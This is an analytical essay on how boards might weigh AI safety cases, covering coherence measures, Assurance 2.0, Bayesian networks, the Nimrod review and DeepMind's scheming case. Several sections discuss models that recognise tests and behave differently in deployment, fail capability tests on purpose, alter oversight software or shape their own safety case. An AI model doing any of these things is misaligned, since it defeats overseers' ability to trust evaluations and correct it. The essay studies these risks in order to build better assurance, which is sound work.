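This expert's prior beliefs explain the result. They were almost certain that the specification was correct, but gave a system built to a correct specification less than a 1% chance of being free of faults. They also expected verification to catch nearly any fault if the specification was correct. Passing verification is therefore about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is right. A pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong,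 the oracle almost certainly is too, so the 10,006 successful tests provide little evidence.

Favorable evidence can lower confidence in a single-leg argument in the same way. With different starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because a faulty test oracle becomes a more likely explanation for the absence of failures.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. Some of the numbers look odd, such as the near-certainty about the specification. They found no case in which successful testing and successful verification each raised confidence alone but adding the testing to the verification lowered it, and they proved that this cannot happen if the claim is that the system never fails. The examples still show that a board cannot assume every favourable result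 helps.

### One model answers every test

Pieces of evidence in an AI safety case can agree because of common causes, and several are likely. The same developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to include. If the tests share a method, such as one program that grades every answer, a flaw in that method can affect all of them. A structured argument can also use the same result twice. Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that a single item of evidence may support more than one step, so two branches that look separate may rest on the same experiment.

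The hardest common cause to remove is the model itself, because it takes every test. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave well in tests and differently in deployment. That ability alone, rather than safety, might then explain a long run of passes.

Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, but there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model recognises all the tests and passes them as often as a safe one. These figures are invented. If the model had a 0.5 probability of being safe before testing, a run of passes has the following effect:

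| Tests passed | Probability of safety if the tests were independent | Probability of safety with shared recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.83 |

The middle column treats every pass as if it were as strong as the first. In the last column, the likelihood ratio for the whole run cannot fall below 0.2, the chance that an unsafe model recognises the tests. More tests of the same kind therefore cannot push the probability above 0.83. To reach 0.99 with such tests alone, the board would need to put the chance of recognition at about 1% or less. A single piece of evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, would raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.94, more than another hundred tests would.

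One of the abilities DeepMind's scheming case tests for is situational awareness. A model with this ability might recognise both tests and fail them on purpose, so the two results would not be independent.

With the illustrative probabilities for Gemini, two independent failed tests raised the probability that it lacks at least one ability from 0.85 to 0.98. Suppose instead that a model with awareness has a 50% chance of deliberately failing tests, and that if it does, it fails each one as often as a model with neither ability. The probability then rises only to 0.90. If such a model were certain to do this, the probability would fall slightly, to 0.845. It falls because the failed tests make it less likely that Gemini has stealth but no awareness, which is one of the cases in which DeepMind's conclusion holds. A model like that would probably have passed the stealth test.

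### What an assessor needs to know about the sources

An assessor has to know where two results came from before counting them as separate support. If one is a summary of the other, or both come from the same test run, they are one piece of evidence. The developer would also have to disclose any tests it ran but left out, since reporting only favourable results can make the evidence seem to agree when the full set of results does not.

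For the results that remain, the assessor should ask how likely the second would be, given the first, if the claim were false. This often depends on something the results share, such as a grader, a threat model or the tested model's ability to recognise a test. A rough upper limit on the chance that this shared factor produced all the results is enough to show how much further testing could achieve, so the assessor doesn't need to know every probability in the network. If the limit is 20%, a board that wants high confidence needs a different kind of evidence.

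Without any such estimate, an assessor might treat all the results that share a possible cause as a single report. This is usually cautious, but favourable results can make a claim less probable, as Littlewood and Wright's examples and the DeepMind calculation in which an aware model is certain to fail on purpose show. The assessor therefore also has to consider whether the results look better than a safe system and honest tests would normally produce.

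## Does coherence show that a safety argument is sound?

A safety argument can fail even when its evidence is independent, because one of its steps doesn't follow or one of its premises is false. Coherence measures don't check for either fault. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a method that tries to check for both.

### How Assurance 2.0 judges soundness

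Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of writing and reviewing safety cases. It treats the argument as an informal proof, so the subclaims in each step must guarantee the claim above them. Most steps therefore include a side-claim that closes a possible gap. For example, if an author divides "the system is safe" into one subclaim per hazard, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the author has considered the hazards both individually and in combination. If the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, something is missing, and the author should either find it or record the doubt.

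Validity then depends largely on structure. The later *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a connected diagram with a single top-level claim, in which every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Software can check most of these requirements, but not whether the premises are true.

For premises that rest on evidence, an assessor asks whether the weight of the evidence passes a threshold. This weight is different from the final probability of the claim. If sandbagging makes a stealth test worthless, the claim that Gemini lacks the stealth still has a probability of 0.8, so a rule that accepted any claim above 0.75 would accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby measure weight by comparing the claim's probability before and after the evidence, or by asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. They don't insist on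 exact figures and expect most assessors to apply the idea informally.

Some of their formulas are the ones that coherence measures average. The "Shogenji" formula they also discuss measures how well evidence justifies a claim and is not Shogenji's coherence measure.

Evidence can be strong and still support the wrong claim. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. "The fuselage takes more damage than the engines" and "armour would save more planes on the fuselage" fit together well, but the data came only from planes that had survived. Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate the claim about what someone measured from the claim about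 what the measurement means, and require a justification for moving from the first to the second. DeepMind's case needs such a justification to move from the model's failure on proxy tasks to the claim that it lacks stealth in deployment.

They also require evidence for every part of a compound claim. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is red, as the ace of hearts is, stays at 1/2. Similarly, a good test of a monitor raises the probability of the combined claim that the monitor works and staff respond to it, but provides no evidence about whether staff respond.

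The last requirement is a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument. Reviewers attach each doubt to the part of the argument it threatens, and someone investigates it. The author then either repairs the argument or records why the doubt was mistaken. The search can stop when the argument is indefeasible, meaning the team has considered credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts can stay if the team judges their risk acceptable. For example, if a system tolerates two simultaneous faults, the team might accept the small chance of a third and record it.

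A verdict of "sound" is still a human judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people cannot know their premises are true and can only try to reach a well-defended belief that they are. The verdict is also yes or no, so it can't rank two arguments that both pass. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly had in mind conventional systems, whose designers can explain why the system should be safe. In their earlier report, they warn that finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning.

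### Coherent claims, bad arguments

Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent subclaims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all ten are true is about 0.90, but their Shogenji score is 1, the neutral value. Two equivalent claims, each with a probability of 0.3, have a joint score of 0.3 / 0.09, or about 3.3. All six measures in the earlier tables rank the pair above the ten subclaims, even though an argument that needs the pair has a 70% chance of depending on false claims.

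Each of the ten subclaims could pass a demanding threshold when judged on its own, yet there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is false. This is a reason to estimate the probability of the whole argument as well, which Bloomfield and Rushby do only after judging it sound.

Coherence doesn't show that the steps are valid either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the measures give a set the same score regardless of the order of its claims, so no claim has a special role as the conclusion. For example, the argument "The agent cannot send any data outside the company, so it cannot send the model's weights outside" is valid. Swapping the premise and the conclusion makes it invalid, since a filter might block the weights and let other data through. If the claim about all data has a probability of 0.6 and the claim about the weights 0.8, both arguments have a Shogenji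 score of 1.25.

### Scoring premises together with their conclusion

A board might reasonably put the whole argument into the formula, conclusion included. The simplest case has two independent premises, A and B, and a conclusion C that is true exactly when both are. For instance, A might be that the monitor flags every sabotage attempt, B that staff stop every attempt it flags, and C that both safeguards work. The scores below follow from the definitions of the measures and do not come from a published study:

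| Probability of each premise | Probability of the conclusion | Shogenji | Overlap | Mean difference support | Fitelson | Roche | Hartmann–Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.095 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.255 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 4.33 |

As the premises become less probable, four of the six scores rise. With Shogenji's measure the reason is easy to see. Two independent premises score 1 by themselves. Adding C multiplies that by the probability of C given the premises, which is 1, divided by the probability of C alone. The result is:

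Shogenji(A, B, C) = 1 / P(C) = 1 / [P(A) × P(B)]

For arguments of this form, with any number of independent premises, the Shogenji score is the reciprocal of the conclusion's probability. The measure therefore always ranks the argument with the least probable conclusion highest.

Good evidence for the premises can lower the coherence score. If the developer tests each premise separately and the tests have x = 1/9, the probability of each premise rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A board that recalculated the score with the new probabilities would see it fall from 4 to 1.23.

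Overlap and Roche's measure fall along with the probability of the conclusion, so they rank the arguments in this table correctly. But the conclusion has no effect on overlap. As with the penguin claim about Tweety, adding C leaves the score unchanged, so 0.82 is the score of the two premises alone. Overlap can also rank arguments wrongly when the premises within an argument differ in probability. Premises of 0.95 and 0.5 give a conclusion of 0.475 and an overlap of 0.49, while two premises of 0.68 give a less probable conclusion, 0.46, and a higher overlap, 0.52. Roche's measure ranks those two arguments correctly, but it scores premises of 0.99 and 0.4 slightly above two of 0.68, although the first pair gives a less probable conclusion, 0.40 compared with 0.46.

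Ewing's definition of coherence requires each claim to follow from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with two claims and their conjunction, the same set as A, B and C. Any consistent argument of this form meets the strictest standard of coherence that philosophers have proposed, even if both premises are false.

Leaving the top-level claim out of the score would help the board with a two-step argument, but most claims in a long safety case are both conclusions of the claims below them and premises for the claims above. Suppose four independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, lead directly to the conclusion that all four are true. The Shogenji score is 1.52. If the author first combines the premises into two intermediate claims and then combines those, the score rises to 2.32, even though the premises and conclusion are the same.

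### Coherent but cut off from the world

Philosophers have long made a more general objection to coherence, known as the isolation objection. Whether beliefs fit together is a fact about the beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could show what the world is like. The related alternative-systems objection is that an incompatible set of beliefs might fit together equally well.

Two claims, each with a probability of 0.5, illustrate the second objection. Let A be "the monitor works" and B be "the staff respond", with a joint probability of 0.4. The probability that both are false is then also 0.4. "The monitor doesn't work" and "the staff don't respond" therefore have the same separate and joint probabilities as the original claims. Every coherence measure gives both pairs the same score (1.6 on Shogenji's measure), so an argument that the system is safe would score the same as an argument that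 it is dangerous.

Most coherentists answer by giving some beliefs a special status because they are close to experience. Lewis relied on "supposed facts asserted", such as witness reports and memories. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence treats claims that describe observations as acceptable to some degree on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this makes his theory a weak form of foundationalism. Safety engineers make the same concession when they require every branch of a case to end in evidence. This is sensible, but if the evidence connects the argument to the world, a score computed only from the claims can't show that the connection holds.

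Keith Lehrer used "coherence" in a sense much closer to soundness. On his account, a claim coheres with what a person accepts when the person can answer every objection to it. This resembles indefeasibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that it has little in common with mutual support. A board that reads "coherent" in a review should find out whether the reviewer checked that the claims support each other or that every objection can be answered.

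### Coherence reached by suppressing doubts

In their August 2026 work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues try to combine coherence with soundness instead of using one as a sign of the other. They build on Assurance 2.0 and on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding is a connected body of information grounded in fact. They say a decision-maker should have evidence that the argument is valid and sound and can survive challenge, which they call internal coherence. They use "tethering" for the links between the argument and its evidence, including where the evidence came from and whether it is trustworthy. They also ask whether simplifications that are strictly false are true enough for the decision.

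A check for external coherence compares the case with other sources. If the case departs from established practice, the author should say so and explain why. This check can find omissions that a comparison of the document's own claims would miss.

A case has pathological coherence when its author has made it consistent by excluding or suppressing things that belonged in it. Barrett and colleagues give reviewers questions for finding it. These ask whether the author left out awkward facts, whether the author admitted doubts in one place and then disregarded them in the conclusion, and whether the case became consistent only because someone narrowed the boundary of the system. Reviewers should also ask whether the author took other explanations seriously, represented experts who disagreed, and explained anomalies away too easily. If a decision-maker feels uneasy about a case without knowing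 why, that is a reason to examine it with these questions. If the unease remains afterward, it becomes a defeater.

The more detailed of the method's two trials concerned RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. Over twelve weeks, a team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker. The team first considered reusing DeepMind's scheming case but judged it unsound because it had unresolved defeaters. The case also relied on Google's own oversight and concerned harm far above RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The team then designed controls around the agent and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing those controls further.

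The team found two omissions when it compared its argument with outside guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The case did not cover the possibility that an AI agent might influence employees or make malicious ones more capable, or that it might help another attacker gain access. Adding these possibilities would probably have improved the case but made it less tidy.

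In the other trial, the team sketched how the method might apply to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where uncertainty is much greater and most of the support is theoretical or indirect.

These trials show that people can use the method, and the authors report that it exposed problems they would not have seen from the safety argument alone. The trials provide much less evidence that the method finds suppressed doubts. Under pathological coherence, the RobotCorp team recorded only "None identified". Nobody had planted a suppressed fact, and no second team reviewed the same case in the ordinary way. The RobotCorp case was also too immature for a full test. The team did not assess the residual risk, and it could not assess the tethering of the new controls because no one had gathered the evidence. It devised tests of whether a decision-maker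 really understands a case but did not run them.

Those tests matter because of another concern in the same paper, that AI tools can produce documents that look coherent although no person understands them. A safety case used to be some evidence that its writers understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. A language model can now supply consistent terms, linked claims and plausible replies to expected objections with almost no human effort, so a coherent document is weaker evidence that the people submitting it understand the system. Two of the proposed tests address this directly. One would require a decision-maker to defend the case without automated help, and the other would require them to respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw.

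The problem is worse if the system under review helps to write its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a risk in itself, because an agent inside a company could shape the argument or make it too complicated for anyone to follow. They recommend stating in such a case how far its own documents can count as evidence.

Automation can still help with validity. Bloomfield and Rushby have found many safety arguments that use words inconsistently, and they are exploring the use of language models to standardise the wording. This should make real gaps in the reasoning easier to find. It could also hide a disagreement between two teams that the inconsistent wording would have revealed, so reviewers should be able to see the original text.

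### The Nimrod safety case

In the best-known failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing fourteen people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, said in a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he recalled that the fire broke out where the crew could not reach it and where there was no automatic suppression system.

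The aircraft had a safety case, completed about eighteen months earlier. BAE Systems drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to passages of the 2009 review quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The 2009 review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

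According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The review concluded that they had lost the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

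A consistency check might have exposed the problem with the Nimrod safety case, because leaving that many hazards open conflicts with any claim that they were under control. Nimrod is therefore not a clear example of a coherent but unsound case. The people responsible did share a consistent outlook, but they started from the same belief that the aircraft was safe, so their agreement added little evidence for that belief.

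Assurance 2.0 would have made the failure harder to miss. An argument divided by hazard needs a side-claim that the author has identified and dealt with every hazard, and nobody could have supported that claim. The rule about the weight of evidence also applies. Thirty years of flying may have given everyone a high starting probability that the aircraft was safe, but a final probability that is high only for that reason does not show that the safety case contributed anything. A coherence score does not protect against omitted hazards in this way, because it includes only the claims that someone has written down.

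*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recorded that the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod case in its manual for authors, *MASSC Issue 3*, to illustrate common pitfalls.

### Incoherence as a warning

Coherence can't show that an argument is sound, but checking for it can reveal that an argument is unsound. If an argument needs all of its claims and two of them contradict each other, at least one is false and the argument is unsound, however good the evidence looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the important negative role of coherence and says that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. Olsson develops the point in *Against Coherence* (2005), which is otherwise critical of coherence.

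A milder conflict between claims is a weaker warning of the same kind. The chance that at least one of the two Gemini claims is false is 35% in the version where they support each other and 50% in the version where they conflict. The score doesn't show which claim is false. The warning also doesn't apply to every argument, since DeepMind's second branch needs only one of those claims.

In the RobotCorp trial, one part of the safety case used DeepMind's argument to build confidence, while another described it as flawed. The team noticed the conflict when it checked the whole case for consistency, and decided that a future version should drop the branch.

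Contradictions can be harder to find when they involve more than two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jane being taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen, and Karen taller than Jane. Any two of these could be true, but not all three. A safety case might say that a monitor raises 100 alarms a day, that each takes twenty minutes to investigate, and that one employee investigates them all in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who compared these claims two at a time could miss that the work would take more than 33 hours. Shogenji's measure and overlap would both be 0 for these claims only if the person supplying the probabilities had already noticed the contradiction and set the joint probability to 0.

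Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a check that can uncover a conflict the assessor has not noticed. It tests whether the assessor's probabilities are coherent in the statistician's sense, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. By Bayes' theorem, learning the evidence must multiply the probability of the claim by the same factor as assuming the claim is true multiplies the probability of the evidence. In the stealth example, a failed test raises the probability of the claim from 0.8 to 0.92, a factor of 1.15. The probability of a failed test is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.78 overall, which also gives a factor of 1.15. An assessor who put the overall probability at 0.5 would get 1.8 for the second factor, which does not match the first, and would have to reconsider at least one of the estimates.

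These warnings lose their value if developers can remove them by deleting text. Suppose two developers each run a test that casts doubt on their safety case. One reports the result and leaves the conflict unresolved, while the other omits the result. The first developer's case may well score lower, though it is more honest. A board should therefore treat a conflict as a reason to investigate, not as a mark against the developer. When a conflict disappears between drafts, the board should ask whether the developer resolved it with new evidence or just stopped mentioning it.

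## What would it take to score a real AI safety case?

No published study appears to have applied a probabilistic coherence measure to a safety case, for AI or for anything else. Searches find only neighbouring work. Safety engineers calculate how probable a top-level claim is, and computer scientists score sets of keywords, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as probably the most notable result of the coherence debate outside philosophy. A board that wanted to score two safety cases would have to put together a procedure from parts that were designed for other purposes. It might have six steps:

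1. Choose which claims in each case count.
2. Fix their wording before anyone calculates a score.
3. Build a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false claims.
4. Calculate several measures, chosen in advance.
5. Vary the probabilities over the range that assessors find plausible.
6. Report a ranking only if it holds across that range.

Software can do most of the fourth and fifth steps. The first three depend on judgement, and a different judgement can reverse the result.

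### Choosing and wording the claims

A score should cover only claims that the argument needs to be true together. DeepMind's second branch needs only one of its two claims to be true, so the board should replace them with a single claim, "the model lacks at least one of the abilities", and score that with the threat model. With the earlier illustrative figures, the chance that this claim and the threat model both hold could be from 0.75 to 0.85, and the Shogenji score from 0.98 to 1.11, so the figures don't determine whether the two support each other. Somebody would have to judge whether an error in the threat model makes an error in the branch more likely.

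A deeper problem is that coherence scores can depend on how the claims are worded. Moretti and Akiba argue in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* that a set of beliefs should keep the same degree of coherence unless the believer adds essentially new information or drops old information. Otherwise people could make their beliefs more coherent just by rearranging them. They show that the main measures all break this rule.

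The proof for Shogenji's measure starts with any set of claims that might all be true but aren't certain to be. Joining them into one long claim, and pairing it with one of the original claims that isn't certain, gives a new set with exactly the same information. The new set's score is always above 1, because it equals 1 divided by the probability of the repeated claim. Pairing the long claim with a truism instead gives a score of exactly 1. Any such set can therefore count as coherent or neutral, depending on how someone writes it down.

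Suppose A is "the monitor flags every sabotage attempt", with a probability of 0.8, and B is "staff stop every attempt it flags", with a probability of 0.7, and the two are independent. The table scores three ways of writing this argument:

| Measure | A; B | A; A in other words; B | "A and B"; B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference support | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
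| Fitelson | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Roche | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.77 |

The probability that both safeguards work is 0.56 in every column. Restating A raises every score except overlap, and merging A into B's neighbour raises all six. The Shogenji score in the last column would be 1.43 even if A and B conflicted, because it no longer depends on how the two are related.

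An author who knew that the board used Shogenji's measure could raise the score by claiming in one chapter that the monitor flags every attempt and in another that no attempt gets past the monitor. If the board used the overlap measure, the author could combine most of the argument into one broad claim and list one of its parts separately. Such repetition can also be accidental, because long documents summarise their own conclusions and two teams may describe the same safeguard in different words.

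Two rules would undo both rewritten versions: split every claim that joins others with "and", then delete any claim that the rest imply. But claims can be split further and further. "Staff stop every attempt" could become "the day shift stops every attempt" and "the night shift stops every attempt". If each of these claims has a probability of 0.8 and the probability that both are true is 0.7, the split raises the Shogenji score of the whole argument from 1 to 1.09. Before seeing any probabilities, someone has to decide how finely to divide the claims and apply the same standard to both cases, and that person should not work for either developer.

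The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether Moretti and Akiba's objection applies, because the objection treats coherence as a property of bare sets of claims. The encyclopedia treats it as a property of an ordered list of what separate reports assert, so a claim counts once for each report of it. A board could adopt this as a rule and enter one claim for each item of evidence. An author could then no longer raise the score by rewording claims, because rewording adds no new evidence.

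Moretti and Akiba consider a similar defence and reply that the origin of a belief cannot explain why logical reasoning alone would change coherence so much. Safety cases also raise a practical difficulty, because the developer decides how many reports to write. It could raise the score by publishing one experiment as two reports, even though the second depended entirely on the first.

Overlap has the opposite weakness. Oms's *A Remark on Probabilistic Measures of Coherence* proposes a weaker principle than Moretti and Akiba's, that adding a claim a set already implies should not make the set less coherent. Shogenji's measure obeys this principle because the added claim cannot lower the score. Overlap violates the principle, which is why adding a background assumption to the two claims about Gemini lowered their overlap score. An author could therefore raise an overlap score by deleting vague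 but harmless statements.

Oms then argues that even this weak principle, slightly extended, leads any complete and correct theory of coherence into contradiction. The argument uses a set that contains the whole theory plus the statement "this set is not coherent":

1. Suppose the set is coherent. The theory then implies that it is, and adding that implied statement should not lower its coherence. But the enlarged set contradicts itself, so the original set cannot be coherent.
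2. The theory therefore implies that the set is not coherent, which is exactly the statement that was added to the theory. Adding it should not have lowered the theory's coherence either, so the theory is not coherent.

Oms concludes that a theory of coherence must leave some sets of claims undecided. This matters a little in practice, because safety cases make claims about themselves, such as "this argument is complete and consistent". A board can avoid the paradox by not scoring such claims. Oms considers a general ban on them a serious restriction of the concept of coherence, but a board would lose little, since it has to check those claims in other ways.

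### A network instead of a million numbers

Twenty claims can be true or false in 1,048,576 combinations. The probabilities of these combinations must add up to 1, so a full joint distribution requires 1,048,575 numbers, which is too many for anyone to supply one by one.

A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers, because each claim's probability table covers only the factors that directly affect it. If the twenty claims share one assumption and are otherwise unconnected, 41 numbers are enough: the probability of the assumption, plus two probabilities for each claim, one if the assumption is true and one if it is false.

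Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, explain how to turn an argument in Goal Structuring Notation into such a network. They require every step to state the inference rule that leads from its premises to its conclusion. Every item of evidence also needs a supporting claim about how someone produced it, for example that the testing tool was suitable or the reviewers competent. If the premises fit the rule, the belief in a conclusion is at least:

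P(the rule holds) × P(premise 1) × P(premise 2) × … × P(premise n)

This is a lower limit because it ignores the possibility that the conclusion is true even though a premise is false. Nešić and colleagues think this possibility adds very little, and leaving it out avoids having to estimate how safe a system would be if a key premise failed.

Their worked example concerns a system with two hazards. The system counts as acceptably safe if the developer has identified the significant hazards and dealt with each one. They assign 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 to the inferences from review, testing and formal verification, and 0.99 to each of four supporting claims about tools and staff. Multiplying all seven gives a belief of 0.81 in the top-level claim. With eighteen more hazards, each dealt with almost as certainly, the belief falls to 0.56. If evidence then shows that one hazard occurs more often than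 the limit allows, it falls to 0.057.

These changes are sensible, and the results of several earlier methods had barely changed under the same modifications. But Nešić and colleagues chose the starting values to match the belief of about 0.8 that those methods had produced, so the example tests how the model responds to modifications and doesn't show whether 0.81 is accurate.

The network also supplies what a coherence measure needs. The Shogenji scores below are not in the paper but follow from its figures if the board scores every claim about the system, from the individual hazards up to the top:

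| Version of the argument | Belief in the top-level claim | Shogenji score |
|---|---|---|
| Two hazards | 0.81 | about 1.35 |
| Twenty hazards | 0.56 | about 2.8 |
| Twenty hazards, with evidence against one claim | 0.057 | about 275 |

Shogenji's measure scores the version that a board should reject highest by far, because it again gives a higher score to an improbable conclusion. Overlap does much better, since it nearly equals the degree of belief in the top-level claim in all three versions. But then the board could just use that degree of belief.

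Deleting the higher-level claims, as the rule about implied claims requires, doesn't help. The remaining claims score exactly 1 in all three versions because Nešić and colleagues assume that premises are independent once the evidence is known. They defend this by pointing out that most published safety arguments treat premises as independent, and that the formal versions of the notations either forbid dependence or never use it. The assumption is convenient for calculating a belief, but it rules out the departures from independence that a coherence measure of this kind is meant to detect.

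The board would therefore have to add the connections itself. It could include a variable for anything that several claims share, such as a threat model, a supplier or an assumption about what the AI agent can reach, and estimate each claim's probability with and without it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) also uses different methods for subclaims depending on how independent they are. The coherence score would then only summarise the board's estimates.

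Setting a conclusion's probability to zero whenever a premise is false gives the board a cautious lower limit on belief, but it can inflate coherence scores, because a coherence measure uses that zero as if it were the actual probability. Suppose a company could still stop a sabotage attempt by luck after its monitor failed. Ignoring this possibility makes the monitor claim and the conclusion look more closely connected than they are, which raises the scores that measure support.

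The probabilities also have to describe both cases at the same stage, either before or after the evidence is taken into account. Nešić and colleagues' figures already include the evidence, while Bovens and Hartmann's formula starts with probabilities from before the reports and updates them. If the board put updated figures into that formula, it would count the tests twice.

Nešić and colleagues suggest taking the figures from published experiments on how many faults different kinds of software testing and review find. An assessor would probably find much less evidence of this kind for a test of whether a model is hiding an ability, and would have to rely on expert opinion, which is hard to collect reliably.

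### The cost of calculating the scores

Once the board has a network, some measures take little computation. For twenty claims, plain overlap needs two probabilities, Shogenji's measure needs 21 and the Hartmann–Trpin measure needs 22. The measures that average over groups of claims need far more. Koscholke and colleagues' version of overlap takes 28,501 comparisons for ten claims, about 1.74 billion for twenty and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for forty. The measures based on mutual support need twice as many terms because they count support in both directions. Hartmann and Trpin call the averaged version of overlap computationally intractable for large sets. Partly for this reason, they stopped their simulations at seven claims, which already take 966 comparisons per set.

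That seems too pessimistic if the board needs to score only two documents. At a billion comparisons a second, a computer would score an argument with twenty claims in two seconds, although one with forty would take about 190 years. For longer arguments, the board could estimate the average overlap from a random sample of comparisons. Each overlap is between 0 and 1, so a sample of 10,000 would nearly always put the estimate within about 0.01 of the true average.

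Sampling still depends on correct input. Every comparison uses the probability that some group of claims is true, and the network can provide it only if someone has described the connections correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Olsson also objects that the probabilities these measures need are hard to assess. For a safety case, assessing them is a greater obstacle than the amount of calculation.

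### Two constructed cases

Suppose two companies each make a safety case for deploying an AI agent, and each case needs three claims to be true. In case P, the claims are that alarms reach the staff, that the activity logs are accurate and that the shutdown command works. All three rely on the assumption that the agent cannot alter the oversight software, and this assumption has a probability of 0.8 of being true. Each claim has a probability of 0.95 if the assumption is true and 0.5 if it is false, and the claims are otherwise independent. Case Q uses three separate systems, so its claims are independent, and each has a probability of 0.92.

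For P, each claim has an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.5³, or about 0.71. For Q, it is 0.92³, or about 0.78. The scores are:

| | Case P | Case Q |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Shogenji | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Overlap | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Mean difference support | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fitelson | 0.21 | 0.00 |
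| Roche | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Four measures rank P higher, and overlap and Roche's measure rank Q higher. A board that had agreed to report only unanimous rankings would not report a ranking of P and Q, although Q is the better argument on these figures.

P's claims support each other only because the board is unsure about the shared assumption. If it learned that the agent could not alter the software, the three claims would become independent, with a Shogenji score of 1. The same would happen if it learned that the agent could. The score of 1.12 therefore reflects a doubt that affects all three claims at once. Varying the probability of the assumption makes this clearer:

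| Probability of P's assumption | All three claims true | Shogenji | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.638 | 1.18 | 0.663 |
| 0.8 | 0.711 | 1.12 | 0.729 |
| 0.9 | 0.784 | 1.06 | 0.794 |
| Case Q, for comparison | 0.779 | 1.00 | 0.779 |

If the company improved its security and made the assumption more probable, its argument would get stronger but its Shogenji score would fall. The score stays above Q's throughout, so a ranking can stay the same however the inputs vary and still put the weaker argument first over most of the range. Overlap ranks Q higher until the assumption's probability reaches about 0.88, and the probability that all the claims are true is higher for Q until about 0.89. An assessor who could only place the assumption's probability between 0.7 and 0.9 could not rank the cases by overlap, which is reasonable because the better choice changes within that range.

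The scores also depend on whether P states its assumption. Adding it as a fourth claim raises P's Shogenji score from 1.12 to 1.35 and lowers its overlap from 0.73 to 0.70. The rules for choosing claims therefore have to cover assumptions, and both cases have to state theirs.

A shared assumption can help an argument that needs every claim, because it makes the claims tend to be true together. If P's three claims were independent but each still had a probability of 0.86, the probability that all three are true would be 0.64 instead of 0.71. P does worse than Q because its individual claims are less probable, mainly due to doubt about the assumption.

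The opposite is true if the three claims describe backup systems and the company needs only one to work. The probability that all three fail is 2.5% in P, compared with about 0.3% if the claims were independent with a probability of 0.86 each, and about 0.05% in Q. The shared assumption now makes the argument much weaker, but P's Shogenji score is still 1.12.

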